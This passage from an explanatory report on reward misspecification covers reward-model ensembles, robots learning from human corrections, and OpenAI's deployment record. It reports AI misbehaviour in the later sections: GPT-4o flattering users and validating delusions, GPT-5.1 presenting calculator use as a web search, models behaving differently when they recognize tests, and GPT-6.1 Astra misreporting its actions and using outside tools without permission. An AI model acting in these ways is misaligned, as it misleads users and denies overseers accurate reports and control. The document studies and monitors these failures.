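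The third approach is to train several reward models on the same task and look for answers on which they disagree. Their scores should be similar for answers that resemble the training data and may vary widely for answers that don't, because each model extrapolates differently. Developers can treat disagreement as a warning, lower the reward for answers with widely varying scores, or optimize the lowest score any model gives.

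Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each of m reward models makes one error that is common to all of them and another that is its own. If the common errors have variance C and the individual ones have variance E, the error variance of their average score is

C + E/m

With C and E both equal to 1, the typical error is 1.41 for one model, 1.10 for five and 1.005 for a hundred. Each additional model reduces the error by less, and the disagreement between models does not indicate how large C is.

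Optimizing for the worst case can also be too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) found that planning for the worst plausible reward gave a peak gold score of 0.79, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning reached 1.20 or 1.27, depending on the algorithm. Their own method reached 1.43. It compares the policy with the best one available under the same plausible reward, so it doesn't penalize a policy for a prompt on which every option would score badly.

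### An unreliable reward and a missing value

All of these alarms are meant to detect when the policy has moved to answers for which the reward model's predictions are unreliable. A missing value is a different problem, because a reward model can predict the judges' preferences perfectly and still leave out something that matters.

Suppose developers train a homework assistant using judges who compare answers to single questions. The judges look for correctness and clarity, but none considers whether the student will be able to solve the next problem alone. The assistant learns to give complete, polished solutions, which the judges actually prefer. The starting model already gave many such answers, so the new ones needn't be outliers in any representation. Five reward models trained on the judges' choices would probably also give them similar scores.

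The best-of-n example shows how much this can matter. Let the gold score stand for everything the judges express, and suppose that students' independence, in the same units, falls by 0.3 times the KL divergence. Total welfare is then

d(1 − 0.2d) − 0.3d² = d(1 − 0.5d)

Student welfare peaks at d = 1, with about 6 answers per prompt. At d = 2, with about 150 answers, students are no better off than before optimization. The gold score doesn't peak until about 1,400 answers, so between 6 and 1,400 the judges' approval rises while welfare falls. An alarm that goes off at the gold peak would correctly identify when approval stops rising, but much too late to prevent the loss in welfare. Even with a perfect reward model (b = 0), welfare would peak at only about 43 answers.

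The compressed reward model may be especially poor at detecting this kind of loss, even though compression makes its representation useful for spotting strange answers. Training discards whatever doesn't help to predict the judges' choices, so it may remove information about students' independence if the judges ignored it.

Fresh comparisons help correct an unreliable reward because they train the reward model on the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by bd ln k. In the earlier example, two rounds instead of one would raise it from 1.48 to about 2.50 at the same distance. This assumes that a and b stay the same in each round, and the formula must fail if the rounds become too short. But if the same judges answer the same question each time, the second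 round will reward the policy no more than the first for protecting students' independence.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't solve this, because the judge also leaves things out. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and judges that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of correcting them.

Neglecting an unmeasured value can still change behaviour enough to set off an alarm. The COVID agents, for example, ignored political cost and so acted differently from the agent that people had checked. An unusual answer is therefore a good reason to look more closely, even when the reward model seems reliable. Ordinary answers and agreement among reward models are some evidence that the reward still predicts what the judges would prefer, but very little evidence about anything the judges never considered.

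### What a gold model can stand in for

A gold model is useful for studying how a smaller reward model fails, because researchers can measure the true score of every answer and vary the amount of data or the reward model's size while holding everything else fixed. They can also check whether an alarm goes off before or after the true score peaks. Using human judges instead would require a huge number of judgements, since the differences between policies are often small.

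The gold score is still only another model's estimate of quality. Gao and colleagues reproduce some answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave "A sponge", the usual solution, a score of 0.48. It gave 0.55 to an answer about a pothole that lets water through and damages vehicles, so the pothole answer counts as an improvement in this experiment.

Gold and proxy models may also share more errors with each other than either shares with people. Gao and colleagues used the same family of language models for both, and they list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to the real world. If the two models do share more errors, real overoptimization would begin sooner than in their experiments. Aouad and colleagues used different model families, but they also leave human preferences to future work.

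Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiments leave out is the gap between the labels and what people actually intend. Their gold model was trained on human comparisons, so anything the judges overlooked is probably missing from the gold score too, and researchers can't use the peak in that score to tell when the omission starts to matter.

Researchers could study omission more directly by building a gold score from two parts, such as clarity and students' independence, and letting only clarity affect the labels. They could then check whether any alarm responds as independence declines. The COVID simulation comes close to this, but its reward is handwritten rather than learned. Such a test would measure how well the alarms detect a value that researchers deliberately hid, but it couldn't identify which values real judges leave out.

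## Human corrections that reveal a missing value

People who use a system often notice what its designers left out. Suppose someone keeps pushing a robot arm away from a laptop, but the robot's objective covers only the arm's height above the table. The objective can't explain the pushes, which is evidence that it omits something the person cares about. Complaints and workarounds can provide similar evidence, but a correction is easier to analyse because it shows both what the system was doing and how the person changed it.

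### How rational a push looks

Robot designers often describe a task with a short list of features, such as height above the table, and give each one a weight. When a person pushes the arm, the robot adjusts the weights to favour the corrected movement. This goes wrong if the person cares about something that isn't on the list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes an arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but her push also changes the arm's height, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

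Their solution is to estimate how rational the push would be if the person cared only about the listed features. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down, because pushing sideways as well would waste effort. The robot therefore works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

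Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest equivalent push, ‖u‖² is the square of a push's size, and k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push. A high β̂ means the person wasted little effort. A low β̂ means most of the push had no effect on any listed feature, so the person was probably correcting something else.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and the person pushes the arm away from the laptop with 6 units of force while accidentally pressing down with 1 unit. There are two directions, so k is 2.

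| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u\*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units sideways, 1 down | 37 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 unit sideways, 6 down | 37 | 36 | 1.00 |

The two pushes are equally strong, but β̂ is 36 times as high for the second. Since β̂ has no natural threshold, Bobu and colleagues calibrated it on pushes whose purpose they knew. The robot can then estimate p, the probability that a push concerns a listed feature, and use it to adjust the weights:

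new weights = old weights − αp × (change in features)

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. In the full method, p also depends on how much the features changed. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1. If p were 0.05 for the sideways push, the robot would learn a twentieth as much from the accidental change in height as it would with p set to 1.

For the calibration, 12 people each corrected the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup it was carrying. The researchers then calculated β̂ with and without the relevant feature on the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher with the feature listed. Without it, β̂ was close to zero, but the pushes still changed the listed features enough to mislead an ordinary learner.

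Another 12 people corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. When they corrected something outside its list, the new method produced movements significantly closer to the intended ones than the ordinary method. When they corrected something on the list, the two methods did about equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but did not rate the robot significantly higher on understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because the robot had learned to ignore certain pushes without learning what they meant.

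### Finding out what the person meant

The pushes that this robot ignores are the most useful ones for finding a missing value. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature when β̂ is low. The person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other positions. A neural network learns a new feature from about ten such movements, and the robot adds it to its list before reconsidering the original push.

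In a simulator, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features almost as well as experts did, but the researchers had told them which features to teach. The researchers also note that people may not know how to demonstrate something abstract, such as comfort.

β̂ can also stay high when a feature is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body. From one starting position, it correctly found that none of its features explained the movements. From another, some people's movements also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, and it became confident that these people cared about the laptop. Combining all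 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence again, because some of the other people had ignored the laptop. Varied corrections are therefore more informative than many similar ones.

Another approach is to let the person change the surroundings instead of the robot's movement. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table's edge, and the person could have wanted any of these changes. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's movement fixed while the person moves objects until the movement becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the correction must be about the laptop. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models could tell from arm movements which object mattered, but one learned roughly the right feature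 when the laptop was moved instead. The researchers made all of these corrections themselves, so it isn't yet clear how well other people would do.

### Features that people demonstrate unevenly

A value can also be on the list but get too little attention while people teach the robot. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for this by checking how much demonstrations vary. If a person keeps a cup within five degrees of upright every time but passes anywhere from 10 to 60 centimetres from a laptop, they are probably attending to the cup and not the laptop. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

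What counts as wide variation depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate people who attend to each feature and people who ignore it. The robot then chooses the set of neglected features that best explains the variation it has seen:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × P(variance of feature 1 | attended or neglected) × P(variance of feature 2 | attended or neglected) × …

The learner lists the neglected features and requests new demonstrations. When learning from them, it gives the listed features a high weight in the new demonstrations and a low weight in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

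In simulations with four features, one of them neglected in the ten initial demonstrations, this worked better than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on a real robot arm with 12 people. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions, and the researchers measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test movements.

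| What participants received first | Change in reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| A demonstration of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| An explanation naming the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the differences in reward were significant, and they depended largely on the weighting. Without the weighting, the explanation condition also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. Using the weighting only after an explanation makes sense, since otherwise nobody knows which feature the person was attending to. Because the explanation always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants about all four goals beforehand, the study tested whether a correct question helps but did not test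 whether the robot can work out what to ask.

The robot can't use variance to find a neglected feature that isn't on its list, because it doesn't represent that feature. It can also miss a listed feature. If the laptop is at the far edge of the table in every demonstration, its distance from the arm may hardly vary, which looks like careful attention to the laptop. In simulations with irrelevant objects, Merker and colleagues also used a language model to shorten the list, and told it to exclude any feature whose importance was unclear. This saves people from pointless questions, but it could also exclude a neglected value, whose importance may well be unclear.

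### Unnamed features in preference data

Developers of chat assistants collect corrections on a much larger scale, as choices between two answers. A reward model trained on these choices can learn a preference that nobody has named. Because the model then predicts the choices well, developers can't tell from its fit that their own list of reasons is incomplete. They have to find out which qualities the chosen answers tend to have.

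Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this without a list of suspected features. Their method has three steps:

1. A standard text model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe how the two answers in a pair differ. On average, only about four of these features are active for any pair.
2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words. A second check discards descriptions that don't match the feature on new pairs.
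3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

They applied the method to seven datasets and found some preferences that developers would probably not want a model to learn.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public voting site | Refuses the request | −31 |
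| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |

In the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, one response usually refused a toxic request correctly and the other gave an unsafe answer. People overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that votes on this kind of site do not noticeably favour less harmful answers, whereas preferences in the other datasets it examined do. Movva and colleagues tried an earlier method on the LMArena data, which compresses preferences into written principles (Findeis, 2025, *Inverse Constitutional AI*), but it did not detect the problem.

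Knowing about the preference allowed Movva and colleagues to correct it. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the original model and 25% for random guessing. Its other abilities did not get worse. But the method had shown only that voters disliked refusals. The researchers recognized this as a problem because they already cared about safety.

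The sustainability result shows that such a feature is easy to misread. About 75% of the people who made those choices described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model might still learn to penalize sustainability even when it is relevant.

The 32 features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Developers could look for further unnamed values in the remaining third, where choices are predictable but the named features don't explain them. Some of that gap may reflect details that a short list of features can't capture.

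People's choices between answers can reveal a value only if the answers differ in it. If both answers to a homework question always give the full solution, students can't show that they would have preferred a hint. Movva and colleagues found that the way developers generate answers strongly affects which preferences the choices can reveal. PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 models, mostly captured differences in style and in willingness to answer. Community Alignment, a dataset built by asking one model for four answers with diverse values, captured more differences in content. Developers can check whether the answers differ in a value before they pay anyone to choose between them.

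### Other reasons for an unexplained correction

Even when no known feature explains a correction, its cause may be something other than a missing value. Developers can test each rival explanation by checking what it predicts.

| Explanation | What to expect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Unexplained parts cancel out | Combine many corrections from similar situations |
| Error | The person regrets the correction | Show them its result and ask whether to keep it |
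| Disagreement | Each person is consistent, but people differ | Collect repeated corrections from the same people |
| Mistaken belief | The correction changes once the person understands the system | Explain the system and ask what outcome they wanted |
| Missing value | One new feature explains corrections in new situations | Add the feature and test it on fresh corrections |

Separating a missing value from noise can take many corrections. Suppose people push a robot arm away from a laptop with an average of 1 unit of force, but individual pushes vary with a standard deviation of 3 units. Detecting that average with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power takes about 71 pushes. Analysts also have to measure each push relative to the laptop, because if the laptop is on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, the pushes will cancel out and a real concern will look like noise.

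People can also appear to make errors because a feature in the model has the wrong form. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately, so single demonstrations were hard to interpret. Combining all 12 demonstrations revealed the right feature.

Disagreement can hide a preference that some people hold consistently. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points were unpopular overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of people preferred them. In a model of the average person, those people's choices would look like mistakes. Because the dataset records who made each choice, the researchers could estimate each person's preference separately, which improved predictions of their later choices.

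Mistaken beliefs are harder to handle because the person may correct the system consistently and still not get what they want. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up the switches. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor sends the agent to the unsafe state, so one that worked would look wrong to them.

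Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the agent ask which states it should reach or avoid. In simulated grid worlds, the agent needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task. But it already had access to the simulated person's beliefs about the world, which a real system would have to find out.

The same confusion could arise with a video feed. A viewer might press "not interested" on every video after midnight, hoping that the feed will stop. If the company concludes that the viewer dislikes those videos, it will show different ones, and the viewer may stay up even later. Asking what the viewer hoped would happen could reveal that the viewer is losing sleep.

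### What the effort reveals

The effort people put into a correction may also help estimate the marginal welfare of a missing value. In Bobu and colleagues' model, people weigh the benefit of a push against its effort, which grows with the square of the force. They push harder until a little more force is no longer worth the effort. At that point, the marginal benefit of moving the arm is proportional to the force, so someone who stops at 6 units values a little more distance from the laptop twice as much as someone who stops at 3.

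Ngui and colleagues similarly suggest that the smallest correction that makes a robot's behavior acceptable could reveal how much a preference is worth, though they have not yet tested this. People differ in strength and patience, so comparing one person's corrections over time would be more reliable than comparing corrections from different people. If someone's unexplained pushes became steadily harder, the missing value might be growing scarcer, even if nobody had named it yet.

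Fewer or weaker corrections don't necessarily mean the problem has gone away. People correct only what they notice and think they can change. A viewer who has pressed "not interested" for a month without getting to bed any earlier may stop pressing it.

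## What happened in deployed chat assistants

ChatGPT users can rate an answer by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was trained partly on these ratings. The update flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI and reporters have since published an unusual amount about how it passed OpenAI's tests.

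### A reward for being liked

OpenAI trains each update on several rewards at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, as well as changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

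Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose that making an answer slightly more flattering lowers the primary reward by 1 point and raises the rewards for pleasing people by 3 points. If the pleasing rewards have a share w of the total weight, flattery changes the total reward by

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

At a share of 10%, flattery lowers the model's score by 0.6 points, so training discourages it. If three separate changes each add 10 percentage points, the share reaches 30% and flattery raises the score by 0.2 points. A team that tested any one of the changes alone would find that training still discouraged flattery. Together, the changes can stop training from protecting honesty even if no one decided that honesty matters less.

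In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone might enjoy compliments at first but find them grating after several weeks.

The update's system prompt, the hidden instructions that OpenAI gives the model, may also have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted the prompt and found an instruction to match the user's "vibe".

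### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence when it decided to launch the update.

| Check before launch | Result | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Supported the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off | Overruled |
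| Safety evaluations | No reason to block the launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Launch test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none | None |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests examine thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the update on the same kind of feedback, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had worked. This made the A/B test a less independent check than the second test in Texas, which teachers weren't preparing students for.

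*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful, and one called HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate people and keep conversations going. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

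OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

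It isn't clear why people in the A/B test liked HH when the public mocked it. They may have judged one answer at a time, whereas people on social media could compare many answers and see that ChatGPT was praising everyone. Or most users may have liked HH while a vocal minority hated it. The complaints show that the update had a serious fault, but not that it made the average user worse off.

### Known risks and overruled warnings

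OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. It had instructed models to avoid it in the Model Spec, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. None of this had led to a test that could stop a launch, although Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. The Model Behavior team then noticed the problem in HH, and OpenAI launched anyway, so better detection would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to act on it.

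OpenAI had no measurement of how much more sycophantic the update was or of its effect on people. It has since admitted it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

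In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. A few of the 981 used it far more than the study required, and they were more likely to end the month with lower well-being than they started with. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that such effects are likely to be confined to a small group and may disappear in platform-wide averages. Participants chose how much extra time to spend, so the study can't establish that heavy use caused the decline, and people who felt worse may have turned to ChatGPT more.

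OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update doubled that share, an A/B test would need about 34,000 users per group to detect the rise, even if someone checked every user's conversations for those signs. A test that recorded only ratings and visits would probably miss the rise, however many users it included.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI restored GG, the version it had released in late March, because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. But Altman had conceded that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI had reacted to the sudden jump in sycophancy in April, then returned to a level that was already too high. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who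 had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, or how many would have happened with a less agreeable model.

Case reports like these prove that a failure can happen in a particular way, but they don't give a failure rate. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, but that doesn't mean one update in five fails, because the others may have had faults that were harder to see, and a company chooses which faults to explain. For example, OpenAI left the daily return visits out of its account, and they became public only through its employees. The cases people hear about are also more likely to be sudden and embarrassing than slow.

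### GPT-5 and the loss of warmth

If warmth and honesty both have diminishing returns, honesty should become the binding constraint when a model flatters everyone, and warmth should become the binding constraint if the correction goes too far. OpenAI came close to testing this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions.

The correction worked by some measures. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But many users called GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend.

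Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, measured the reaction on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Between 7 and 14 August, 1,332 of the forum's 4,898 posts expressed anger at the new version, objected to losing GPT-4o or complained about missing conversations. At least 406 of these, or 30.5%, involved emotional support or attachment. In OpenAI's usage data, companionship and social or emotional issues made up only about 2% of messages. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since upset people are more likely to post, but they suggest that a use can matter far more to people than its share of messages implies.

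OpenAI kept GPT-4o available after the protests and later let people choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". In October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. Daily use can't show whether GPT-5 lacked warmth, because it would also fall if people had been coming back for flattery they no longer got.

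Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Fortune estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that the newest model, GPT-5.2, was cold as well.

A moving constraint is only one explanation for this history. OpenAI raised another in its first statement, when it pointed out that one default can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

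| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth became the binding constraint | People who disliked the flattery also find GPT-5 too cold | Complaints changed direction, but may have come from different people |
| Different users want different things | Each person's preferences stay the same, and a choice of personalities helps | OpenAI added the choice, but some people still wanted GPT-4o |
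| People dislike change | Complaints fade as people get used to the new model | Few still used GPT-4o daily after six months, but some were still upset |
| GPT-4o had created attachments | Complaints come mainly from people who had grown attached to it | Nearly a third of complaints involved emotional support or attachment |

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* favours dislike of change as the explanation, and says that the Google Docs team released new features slowly for this reason. Several of these explanations could be partly right. Telling them apart would take repeated answers from the same people, but most people on the Reddit forum post only once. OpenAI could ask a fixed panel of users to rate honesty and warmth separately before and after each update. If the same people moved from wanting more honesty to wanting more warmth, that would be good evidence that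 the binding constraint had moved.

Offering several personalities is a natural response if people want different things, but a habit rewarded in one personality can spread to the others during training. *OpenAI's goblin postmortem*, a blog's account of a fault in GPT-5.1, describes a "Nerdy" personality whose reward favoured playful metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The rest of the model had picked up the same habit and produced the other third. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to notice, but a tendency to flatter could spread in the same way and be much harder to see.

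### A warning in public posts

People may describe a new use of a product in public before its maker thinks to measure it. Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did on preference data, to find recurring topics without listing them in advance. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it both began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

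That pattern is easier to see afterwards, so the researchers also built a monitor called PuLSE, which reads posts in the order they appeared. It works in three steps:

1. It learns a set of topics from the early posts, and people choose which ones to track.
2. Each day, it tests whether a tracked topic has become more than 5% more common than it was before tracking began.
3. It also checks how well its topics describe new posts, and learns a new set when the fit gets noticeably worse.

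PuLSE uses sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, here to 10%, however long the monitoring continues.

On the historical data, the monitor would have flagged therapy posts as early as 29 October 2024, almost six months before the sycophantic update, but only with topics it had relearned in April 2024. The first set of topics, from March 2023, included one for therapy, but it described later posts too poorly to trigger an alert.

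The researchers chose to track therapy after the outcome was known. An analyst in 2024 might have ignored it, or tracked gratitude towards ChatGPT instead, which would have triggered an alert at around the same time. More posts about therapy don't necessarily mean more harm, since about 20% of them described ChatGPT's positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An alert like this gives a company a reason to survey the people involved, but it doesn't justify withdrawing the product.

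Companies can also look for unexpected uses in their own traffic. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) uses a language model to summarize conversations and group similar ones, so analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats. It can reveal that people are seeking companionship, but the 2% figure suggests that a group's size is a poor guide to how much is at stake for its members.

### Replaying real conversations

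OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for some failures before launch. OpenAI takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automated audit searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Grader models count the familiar kinds to produce a forecast, which OpenAI can check against real traffic after launch.

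An audit of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 found one new kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator but presented this to users as a search. Calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after launch. The forum user Jayjader quotes an earlier OpenAI post that traces it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The audit was retrospective, so it shows that OpenAI could have found the problem before releasing GPT-5.1.

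Tests that replay real conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real traffic as tests, but it recognized traditional tests almost every time. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass the traditional tests and still misbehave with users.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) examined 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, however, replay was not significantly better than assuming no change. For example, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was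 35.2. The paper attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

Replay can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 answers, a company needs to replay about 600,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A million answers give only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million. The audit must also detect the failure when it appears.

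Replay would probably have made the April 2025 problem obvious if someone had asked a grader to compare flattery in the old and new models' answers. It is less suited to detecting harm that depends on how people respond. The user's messages are fixed, so replay can't show that someone has started talking to the model for six hours a day. The earlier answers in each conversation also come from the old model, so replay hides any tendency of the new model to become more agreeable as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with longer simulations did not meaningfully improve its forecasts, but they may not have tested for this tendency. The study also excluded temporary chats, which people may prefer for their most private problems.

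External auditors could use public data to run a less accurate version of the method and look for some problems without depending on what a company discloses. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add a sycophancy test, give more weight to expert testers and let some users try models early.

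There is some evidence that these promises changed what OpenAI does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts from replayed internal coding work and a section on mistakes that users had reported. OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation that could block even its own staff from using the model.

In the clearest example, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted its models to be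 safe both internally and for users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The two faults may be related to the model's strengths. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks without help has a reason not to stop and ask, because every question delays the result. Getting permission would then be a neglected value that matters more as agents become able to do more on their own. The press reports don't establish that this happened.

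OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, about seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1.

In 2025, OpenAI let good user metrics outweigh the testers' doubts, but in 2026 it gave bad alignment results more weight than better performance. This is progress, but the second decision was easier in one respect, because OpenAI already had tests for deception and for acting without permission, and GPT-6.1 did badly on them. HH had passed every formal test, and the only warning came from testers who thought it felt wrong. OpenAI has promised to block a launch on that kind of evidence too, but the GPT-6.1 decision doesn't show whether it would.

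## Building an early-warning system for a learned objective

Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had no rule for when testers' unease should stop a launch. A company needs to write such rules early, because once a popular model is ready there will be good arguments for launching it.

Developers can build a workable system for a chat assistant that learns from user ratings in five steps. They list values that the ratings may leave out, choose an early sign of trouble for each, assign each a held-out measure, set the alarm rules, and decide in advance what they will stop if an alarm goes off.

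### Values, traces and measures

The developers can start the list by asking whom an answer might harm without the harm showing in the rating. A user who rates an answer within seconds doesn't yet know whether the advice was right, and a partner or colleague whom the user complains about can't rate it at all.

| Value | Why ratings may miss it | Early trace | Held-out measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about unwelcome facts | Reassurance is pleasant, and people may never learn that it was wrong | More users ask for a blunter second answer | Experts code random conversations for misleading reassurance |
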